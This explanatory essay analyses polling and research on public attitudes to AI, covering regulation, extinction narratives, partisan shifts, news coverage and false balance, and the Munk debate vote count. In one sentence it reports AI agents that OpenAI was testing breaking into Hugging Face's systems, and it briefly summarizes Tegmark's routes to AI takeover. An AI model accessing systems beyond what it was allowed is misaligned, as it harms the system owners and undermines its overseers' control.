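All six countries are rich Western democracies, and opinion elsewhere can be very different. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 19 per cent of Indians and 16 per cent of South Koreans, according to New Space Economy. But about 61 per cent of South Koreans said they were equally concerned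 and excited.

In a survey of nine countries, Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* found that people used AI, saw its benefits and wanted it regulated rather than banned. But most of the detailed research comes from the United States and Britain, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* cautions against applying it to other regions.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

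In December 2025, Fox News asked American voters to choose who should regulate AI. The technology industry came first with 28 per cent, followed by state governments with 26, Congress with 24 and the president with 11. Industry probably came first because the poll listed Congress and the president separately, and together they had 35 per cent.

A May 2026 poll let voters assign a "great deal" of responsibility for AI regulation to more than one group, and 54 per cent assigned it to the industry, 51 per cent to the federal government and 39 per cent to the states. Gallup also allowed more than one answer, and 54 per cent chose government rules while 53 per cent chose rules that companies write together. Respondents don't seem to see government and industry as rivals. Some may also mean that companies are responsible for what they build, not that companies should write the law.

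When pollsters ask people to choose between government and companies, more choose government. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent. In Verasight's, 49 per cent would give the government the final say in a dispute over safety, 16 per cent would give it to the companies, and the rest were unsure. Gallup found that only 16 per cent would let each company write its own rules.

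In Gallup's survey, 72 per cent of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48 per cent who wanted the government to do it and 37 per cent who wanted the company that made them to. This fits the appeal of outside audits, although few people have probably considered who would pay the auditors.

People can prefer that the government regulate AI without trusting it to do so well. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Pew's 2025 study comparing the public with experts had found almost the same share of adults, 62 per cent. Yet two-thirds in the ABC poll thought the government should be doing more, just as people can want more police while thinking the police do a poor job.

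Companies fare no better. Verasight found that 43 per cent thought the industry's proposed regulations were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, so most people who had a view of these proposals suspected something like regulatory capture. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a poll for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, in which 8 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority. Demand Progress wanted a low number, but Verasight's result makes it plausible.

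Neither party has won much trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent of people trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. In the ABC poll two weeks later, 49 per cent trusted neither. AP-NORC also let people say they trusted both equally, and nearly two in ten did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. That option may account for much of the difference between the two polls.

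The same poll answers can support either side of the preemption debate, depending on how they are added up. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 16 per cent of respondents would bar state AI laws, 50 per cent would let states act until Congress passes a law, and 20 per cent would let states make their own rules without that limit. The institute adds the last two groups together and reports that 70 per cent want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could add the 50 per cent to the first group instead and report that 66 per cent want states to give way to Congress, now or later.

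### What survives a change of question

Few people want AI to develop faster with fewer rules. Only 8 per cent in the AP-NORC poll and 6 per cent in the Fox poll called its progress too slow, and 9 per cent in Gallup's poll preferred speed to safety rules. The finding that most people prefer binding safeguards to none is about equally reliable, but the size of that majority is not. Support for a pause or ban can shift by tens of points depending on the alternative the question offers.

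The gap between the parties depends on the subject. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans were 5 points apart on both the off switch and mandatory standards. They were 22 points apart when AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, and 26 points apart when ABC asked whether the government was doing enough. Unlike the off-switch question, those two gave Republicans a reason to treat them as questions about Trump, who opposes a slowdown and runs the government.

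Findings on ideology are also mixed elsewhere. Across their seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulating AI. But *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), which used a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, found that support for legal requirements varied with voting intention and with opinion of the EU's planned rules. The results may differ because party loyalty is not the same as ideology, and because the Germans had a specific EU proposal to consider.

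Age is the least reliable guide to opinion. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. The AI Policy Institute found the reverse, with 41 per cent of voters under 35 and 73 per cent of those 65 and older more concerned than excited. Young people may dislike what AI does to society but still find it exciting to use. That can't explain why the order also reversed between two Fox News polls, both of which asked about pace. In December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour slower development, but six weeks later the older voters were more likely to say that AI was moving too fast. A poll of about 1,000 people includes so few voters under 30 that chance alone could reverse the order.

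## Do news coverage, expert warnings and incidents change public opinion?

To tell whether public opinion has changed, researchers need either an experiment or a question that pollsters repeat in the same words, because comparing polls that asked different questions can't show a change. In an experiment, they show a news story to randomly chosen participants and compare their answers with those of participants who didn't see it, so any difference beyond chance must come from the story. But participants answer minutes after reading what a researcher gave them, which isn't how most people come across the news. Repeated polls track opinion through real events, but these tend to happen close together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed people's minds.

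### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Many critics believe warnings about existential risk distract from the harm AI does now. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a view that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The House of Lords thought exaggerated fears about existential risk must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar says that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

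*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so the writing style hardly differed between groups.

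Depending on the experiment, people then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely it is to happen within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if none of the predicted effects existed, 69 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four false positives.

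| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, as if one reader in four had moved up a point and the rest had not changed. In February, the headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted people from that harm.

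Only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June experiment, which was larger, found a slight rise. Its published figures imply a 95 per cent range from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans.

A more serious problem is that people can rate every danger nine out of ten but have limited attention, so ratings may not show whether one danger distracts them from another. Hoes and Gilardi partly answer this by reporting that bias, misinformation and job losses remained people's top priorities even after they had read about extinction. But reading five headlines in one afternoon is a weak substitute for months of coverage. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

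### Distraction inside institutions

The critics could also accept every number in that table and keep their argument, because it doesn't require newspaper readers to care less about bias. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. In this version, talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. Those effects then draw effort away from helping the people AI harms today.

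Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction causes the effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Extra money could also pay for work on present and future risks alike. As for executives, they signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside many academics and campaigners who had no shares to protect. (One of the paper's writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

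These replies show that the critics haven't proved their case, but not that the critics are wrong. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They treat Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence about individuals, which leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

California offers a little evidence that arguing about AI catastrophes doesn't distract legislatures from present harms. In the month before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including measures against election deepfakes. The argument about catastrophes may still have used up committee hours or lobbyists' time that would have produced stronger bills. Testing this would require counting hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after 2023, and comparing AI with a subject where no such argument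 took place.

### Party leaders and agreeing experts

Reading about a present harm can also increase support for drastic remedies. In an experiment for *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), 1,985 Americans either read nothing or read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, run their own operations or reach voters. Support for stopping AI development rose among those who read about deception. Fake videos of candidates have little to do with extinction, but they give people another reason for caution when a pollster asks about a moratorium.

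Some of the clearest evidence on party cues comes from other issues. Donald Trump has often supported both sides of a question, so in a study published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could tell some Americans that he backed a liberal policy, such as a higher minimum wage, and others that he backed the conservative alternative. Republicans tended to follow him in either direction, especially those who knew little about politics. If the same holds for AI, Trump's opposition to a slowdown should influence Republicans regardless of what they think of the arguments.

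The influence of experts on public opinion depends a lot on whether they agree. Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2015 that telling Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change raised their estimate of the scientific consensus by more than ten points. A 2024 experiment in 27 countries confirmed that such messages correct people's idea of what scientists think, but they raised worry only slightly and had no direct effect on support for public action.

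News that experts disagree can affect opinion more. In 2014, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that hearing about even a small minority of sceptical scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental regulation. On AI, the sceptics are more than a small minority, and they include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner. People who read Hinton's warning will probably soon read LeCun's reply, so we should expect expert warnings about AI to move the public less than a near-unanimous warning would. Field's small experiment with machine learning researchers is consistent with this, since such warnings had no more effect than an article about misuse.

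### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent within a decade, and the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news about those calls.

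The news agency Reuters and the pollster Ipsos have asked Americans about AI often enough to allow some comparisons.

| Reuters/Ipsos question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about increased use of AI | 68% in 2023 | 73% in June 2026 |
| AI has a negative effect on society | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| Fear for humanity's future | About the same in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 |

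The rise from 36 to 39 per cent looks like the effect of a frightening September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's had about as many, the standard error of the change is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,280 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,280) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.7 points, and closer to 4 once we allow for the weighting that makes a sample resemble the population. So the true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise of 3 points, Reuters would need some 4,000 people in each poll.

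The Straits Times adds that 39 per cent was the highest figure since Reuters began asking in March. This is weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it sounds, because if Reuters had polled four times and opinion had not changed, the latest figure would still have had a one in four chance of being the highest.

Another poll series shows how easily results can shift by 3 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 Americans in February and March whether AI's impact on the country over the next decade would be positive or negative, and 42 per cent said negative. When it asked 1,320 people in June and July, 39 per cent said negative, a drop too small to show that Americans had started warming to AI.

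The Reuters question may also be too coarse to detect a moderate change. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), most Americans call AI's impact on society mixed, while 35 per cent call it negative and 10 per cent positive. Someone who answered "mixed" in August could have become much more worried by September and still given the same answer. August's respondents could also have already heard about the Hugging Face attack, so the comparison is better evidence on the effect of the resignations and the calls to slow down than on the effect of the attack.

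The question about humanity's future has been asked over a longer period, and the answers have hardly changed. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a similar level even earlier, in a poll from May of that year, six months after ChatGPT's release. The wording may have differed, so the figures of 61 and 62 per cent may not be directly comparable, but there is no sign that the public grew steadily more afraid of extinction as the warnings increased.

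Other polls point the same way. In Annenberg's winter survey, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and about two-thirds said the same in ABC's October poll. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost exactly the share that told AP-NORC in late September that it was developing too fast. Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16 per cent did. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75 per cent, so the comparison doesn't suggest a rise.

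By contrast, YouGov published its September 18–21 poll under the title *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). It found that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Concern may have risen, but mostly among Democrats. In May, 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans had said AI was moving too fast, according to YouGov (2026). In AP-NORC's autumn poll, the Los Angeles Times reports, about three-quarters of Democrats still thought so but only about half of Republicans. The pollsters and samples differ, so the Republican drop may be partly an artefact. If it is real, it may be because Republicans heard the September news together with Trump's reply to it.

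Fears about jobs could explain much of any change in opinion in 2026. CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI* reports that in June, before the Hugging Face attack, 53 per cent worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work. A month earlier, the software firm Intuit had announced that it would lay off 17 per cent of its staff. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that worry about jobs rose from 73 to 79 per cent. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already described views of AI as souring. In the September poll for CBS News, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and expectations about jobs divided Americans more clearly than age or party did.

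One result does seem to reflect the break-in. In ABC's October poll, 73 per cent of respondents called AI hacking into secure computer systems a high risk, more than for any other danger listed, according to The Pulse of NH. Job losses came next at 65 per cent, while 33 per cent called human extinction a high risk. Majorities in both parties and every age group were worried about hacking. But people feared hacking long before July, and ABC has no earlier figure for comparison.

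News coverage may affect which subjects people think about more than which side they take. The best evidence is a field experiment that Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White published in 2017. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them randomize the timing of stories on subjects such as immigration and climate. Over the following week, the extra social media posts on each subject came to about 63 per cent of a normal day's total, while the balance of opinion in the posts moved only about 2 points towards the articles' side. A poll of 1,277 people would be too small to detect a shift of that size in opinion about AI, but the rise in attention could still matter a great deal to a politician.

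Pollsters could separate these explanations better by interviewing the same people before and after a major event, so that a shift in the results wouldn't just reflect a different sample. If a poll is already under way when the news breaks, they could also compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after.

### Pew's longer record

Our World in Data points out that long-running, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare. The Pew Research Center has one of the few good series. Since 2021 it has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

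| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans and leaners | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and leaners | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Nearly all the change in the top row happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share of worried Americans rose by 14 points, far more than the margin of error. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the 2022 survey took place in mid-December, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey ran from July 31 to August 6, less than eight months later.

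Those months included the launch of GPT-4, the pause letter, the statement on extinction and Hinton's departure from Google. Polls can't show how much each contributed to the 14-point jump. By 2023 only 18 per cent of adults had used ChatGPT, so most Americans knew it through the news or other people. By 2026, 44 per cent had used it, but overall concern had hardly changed. Personal experience therefore seems a poor explanation for the jump, and news coverage a better one.

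So public opinion can move quickly when a technology is new to people. The average then stayed the same through three more years of warnings. The latest data are from June 2026, so they can't show the effect of that summer's incidents.

Average concern has held steady, but concern within age groups has changed. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that in Sweden the share of adults under 35 who were mainly concerned rose from 24 to 45 per cent in a single year, and that it also rose in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Pew did those interviews between February and May 2026, before the Hugging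 Face attack, so the attack can't explain these increases, and American party politics can hardly explain the one in Sweden. Worry about work might, since young adults in several of the countries were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Comparing people who follow AI news with people who don't can't show whether coverage changes opinion, because worry about AI may also lead people to the news. In about half the countries in Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), people who had heard or read a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. But those who had heard less were often unsure, and someone whose job is at risk has a reason to read about AI.

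### How the parties changed places

Between 2022 and 2023, concern about AI rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. It then fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats, so the average stayed at 52 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) attributes most of this to liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

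Zaller's model predicts a very similar pattern. In early 2023, no party was identified with the issue, and the warnings came from scientists and executives whom voters couldn't easily place on the left or right. Once party leaders took sides, the people most committed to a party had a cue to follow and were also the most likely to have heard it.

Trust in regulation has reversed even more sharply. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the shares of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

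| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The change of president is the obvious explanation for the top row. People were judging Joe Biden's government in 2024 and Trump's in February 2026. The timing supports this explanation. In a March 2025 survey, two months into Trump's term, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, 2025). Little about AI regulation could have changed voters' minds in those two months.

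The change in the second row needs another explanation, because the companies were the same in both years. Technology executives had become visibly close to Trump, which may have made Democrats more suspicious of them and Republicans less. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose from 58 to 75 per cent, while the Republican share barely changed. So the change of president can't be the only cause, unless party loyalty now affects everything people say about AI.

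Even fear of extinction from AI is now more common among Democrats than Republicans, a reversal since 2023. In the May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70 per cent of Trump's voters and 60 per cent of Biden's were worried about AI's threat to humanity, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity's future at risk*. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The questions differed, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

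Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, saw the beginning of this among lawmakers. They surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators then often cooperated across parties, partly because AI did not clearly fit into existing party disputes and partly because they deferred to academics whom neither party distrusted. Cooperation became harder as people tied AI to subjects such as criminal justice, and as vague principles turned into firm rules that somebody would have to pay for. Only about 2 per cent of the offices they emailed took part in the survey, so the case studies are stronger evidence.

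### Whom journalists quote

If news affects opinion, it matters who supplies it, and before ChatGPT that was largely industry. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 per cent were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and around one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

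Coverage in American newspapers was similar. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues examined AI articles in five of them from 2009 to 2018 and found that the articles focused mainly on business and technology and discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks.

Coverage became darker after ChatGPT was released. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins analysed British headlines from early 2023 and found many that warned of impending danger. Hoes and Gilardi cite this study as a sign that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. But in a broader 2025 study of news from 27 countries, Mowafak Allaham and colleagues found that outlets gave more attention to social and legal harms than to existential ones. A week of headlines about extinction may therefore not reflect coverage over a whole year.

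Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also emphasize different dangers. Jacobson and colleagues cite research finding that left-leaning American outlets were more likely to stress the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning ones were more likely to promote its security benefits and warn about abuse by foreign governments. One reader could therefore worry about the local police and another about China, and they could want very different laws.

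Being quoted frequently gives companies influence over the agenda, but it doesn't guarantee friendly coverage. The main sources of alarm in September 2026 were an employee who had just left Anthropic, another who still worked there and the chief executives themselves. A content study that counts industry sources would treat coverage of Coxon's resignation the same way as coverage of a product launch. It would still correctly show that people from a few companies had decided what the argument would be about. None of these studies measured what readers came to believe, so they can't show how much the industry's prominence has changed opinion.

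### False balance

Journalists often try to be fair by quoting one person from each side. When nearly all experts are on one side, this misleads readers about the state of knowledge, which researchers call false balance. In the classic 2004 study, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They found that just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it.

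Experiments show that presenting both sides of a discredited claim can affect readers. In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke gave students different articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Students who read both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided, than those who read only that there was no link.

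In Derek Koehler's 2016 experiments, participants saw exactly how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a statement. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling questions on which economists overwhelmingly agreed from those on which they were split, even though they had also seen the counts. Reading a dissenter's comment seems to lead people to give that side more weight than its numbers justify.

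Calling a report falsely balanced requires knowing how expert opinion divides. That is easy with vaccines and autism, but with AI it depends on the question. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent of researchers wanted more safety research, so an article that quoted one researcher for it and one against would make the field look more divided than it is. The same researchers split evenly between wanting faster and slower AI progress, so quoting one from each side would be fair on that question, except that it would leave out the many who preferred the current pace.

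Balanced coverage can mislead readers about extinction risk in a different way. Suppose a journalist accurately quotes LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction at less than 1 per cent, and Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent. A reader who splits the difference would arrive at about 50 per cent, an estimate that few researchers share. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 10 per cent.

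Even the survey's figures are uncertain, because few of the invited researchers replied. It is also unclear who should count as an expert. Someone who builds language models knows how they work but may know little about how institutions respond to disasters. Climate scientists could also settle much of their argument by measuring what had already happened, whereas the argument about extinction concerns a forecast.

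There is also a reasonable case for giving a minority more space than its share of expert opinion. If one engineer in ten thought a bridge would collapse, most readers would want the local newspaper to give that warning more than a tenth of the article. LeCun could answer that a reporter who follows this rule will always favour whoever describes the worst disaster, however weak the reasons.

One remedy for false balance is for journalists to say where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies, as well as quoting both sides. Megan Imundo and David Rapp found in 2022 that such statements reduced its effect in reports on climate change. An accurate statement about AI would be more awkward. A journalist might write that about half of the researchers who answered a large survey put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at one in ten or higher, and that most of those invited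 didn't answer.

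## What does a staged debate do to its audience's opinion?

A staged debate gives LeCun and a worried colleague an hour or more to answer each other, while a news story might quote only a sentence or two from each. The organisers can also poll the audience before and after. Many of these events are Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a fixed motion. The winner is usually the side with the better vote swing, the change in its share of the audience vote between the start and the end.

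### The Munk Debate on AI

The best-known debate of this kind about AI took place in Toronto on June 22, 2023, about three weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction. It was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series that a charitable foundation has run about twice a year since 2008. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat".

Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Tegmark is an MIT physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter that spring. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Mitchell studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute and is not the Margaret Mitchell who had criticized the letter. The debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall, which has about 2,600 seats, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

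Tegmark described three routes to disaster in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, shortly before the debate. A powerful AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have wiped out other species by cutting down forests for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might tell an obedient AI to do it. Or people might gradually hand over control, because companies, armies and governments run by AI would beat those run by humans. Tegmark thought this third route was the most obvious danger and was surprised that so few people discussed it.

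Bengio based his case partly on his own recent change of mind, and he now thought superhuman AI might come in 5 to 20 years. He argued that the possibility of it ending in disaster was serious enough to prepare for, though he didn't claim to know that it would.

LeCun repeated his usual comparison, telling The Hub that asking in 2023 how to make superhuman AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make jet engines safe. He said machines would have no wish to dominate us unless engineers gave them one, since even among primates that wish comes from living in hierarchies. Baboons and chimpanzees have it, but orangutans don't. He said that if safe AI proved impossible, people would stop building it, as they did with nuclear-powered cars. He called existing language models "intrinsically unsafe" but bet that better designs would replace them within five years.

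The point about orangutans doesn't answer Tegmark's example of the forests, where species died out although nobody wanted to dominate them.

Mitchell thought the scenario was unscientific. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the video that garbles some names, gives her main arguments. She found it incoherent to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every way but lacks the common sense to see that people who ask it to fix the climate don't want to die. She said terrorists could already look up how to make weapons online, and that a complex society puts many obstacles in their way. She added that people had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s.

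The usual reply to her first argument is that a machine could fully understand what we want and still not care. According to a reader's comment under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), nobody made this point clearly when she raised the argument.

### Three points or four?

Before the opening statements, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 per cent against. The organisers also asked people whether what they heard might change their minds, and 92 per cent said yes. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, thought this might be a record for the series.

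Von Wendt, who writes about AI risk and sided with Bengio and Tegmark, reports that the voting system apparently broke down for the closing vote and that the organisers later asked people to vote by email. In the meantime there was a show of hands. He counted the hands of the people visible in the video behind the stage and found nearly a tie. The video also shows a result of 61 to 39 at the end, but it is unclear where those figures came from.

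The organisers eventually published a tally of 64 to 36. A reader copied it under von Wendt's article, along with the organisers' statement that the side against the motion had won by 4 per cent. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also gives 4 per cent, but the organisers' results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now gives the swing as 3 per cent.

Rounding can explain the difference. If support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent, the fall of 3.8 points would round to 4, but the published shares would be 67 and 64, which are 3 points apart. Three points is the better figure to quote because it matches the published shares and the organisers now use it. The unrounded swing could be anything from 2 to 4 points.

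That is a small change to infer from an email vote with an unknown turnout. If 300 of the 2,600 people in the hall replied, and they were a random sample, the margin of error on their 64 per cent would be about 5 points, so the audience as a whole could have moved towards the motion. But the people who answer such an email are not a random sample, which is a bigger problem than the margin of error.

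### How 36 per cent can win

The side against the motion won with just over a third of the vote because the Munk Debates give the win to the side that shifts more of the audience towards it. If the larger share won, a popular opinion would beat an unpopular one before anyone had spoken, and the result would reflect what the ticket-buyers already believed rather than how well the speakers persuaded them.

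But a swing can come from people who don't vote again. Suppose 1,000 people vote at the start, 670 in favour and 330 against, and nobody changes sides. If 15 per cent of the supporters and 3 per cent of the opponents go home early or ignore the email asking them to vote again, support falls from 67 to about 64 per cent.

| | For the motion | Against the motion | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening vote | 670 | 330 | 67% |
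| People who don't vote again | about 100 | about 10 | |
| Closing vote | about 570 | about 320 | 64% |

Even with a turnout of 89 per cent, the sceptics could win by 3 points without persuading anyone if opponents were about 14 per cent more likely than supporters to vote again. The total turnout doesn't matter. If 30 per cent of supporters and 34 per cent of opponents had answered the email, support would also have dropped from 67 to 64 per cent. The winning side's fans may well be more eager to vote, or people who are frightened of AI may be.

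To rule this out, the organisers would have to publish how many people voted each time, along with a table comparing the opening and closing votes of those who voted twice. An anonymous code would be enough to link each person's two votes, and the table would show the swing among these people. It should also include the opening votes of people who didn't vote again, so that readers could see whether one side had lost more of its voters.

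The same table would show how many people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had done so, but that figure is the net change in support, which leaves out switches that cancel each other out. In an audience of 1,000, if 130 of the 670 supporters had become opponents and 100 of the 330 opponents had become supporters, support would still have fallen from 67 to 64 per cent, although 23 per cent of the audience had changed sides.

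The scoring also puts the more popular side at a disadvantage, since it has more people to lose. Suppose the two teams in Toronto were equally persuasive and each won over 9 per cent of the people who had started against them. About 6 per cent of the audience would stop supporting the motion and about 3 per cent would start, taking support from 67 to 64 per cent, which was the published result. So the sceptics could have won without being more persuasive than Bengio and Tegmark.

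The people who changed their votes may not have been persuaded. Converse found that many people give different answers when an interviewer asks them the same question twice. If 9 per cent on each side had answered differently for no particular reason, the result would again be 64 to 36. Someone who knows the rules can also cheat by voting against her own side at the start and for it at the end.

### Four speakers and several questions

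Even if the votes were counted perfectly, it would be unclear what the audience had voted on. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, complained within days of the debate that the speakers kept talking past each other.

LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognize the threat so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fires in cities. An outsider can correctly say that fire hardly ever destroys a modern city, and the fire chief can correctly say that the spread of fire is a deadly serious problem that takes up all her time. A listener who trusted engineers to solve the problem could therefore have voted either way.

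The speakers also argued at length about when superhuman AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion set no date and didn't mention language models. Byrnes writes that if astronomers found a huge meteor that would hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat.

He similarly complains that all four speakers drifted from whether the danger exists to what governments should do about it. These are separate questions. Byrnes, for example, put the chance of extinction within 50 years above 10 per cent and still leaned against the bans on large training runs proposed at the time. We can therefore learn very little from the Toronto vote about support for regulation, although a newspaper could easily present it as a vote on regulation.

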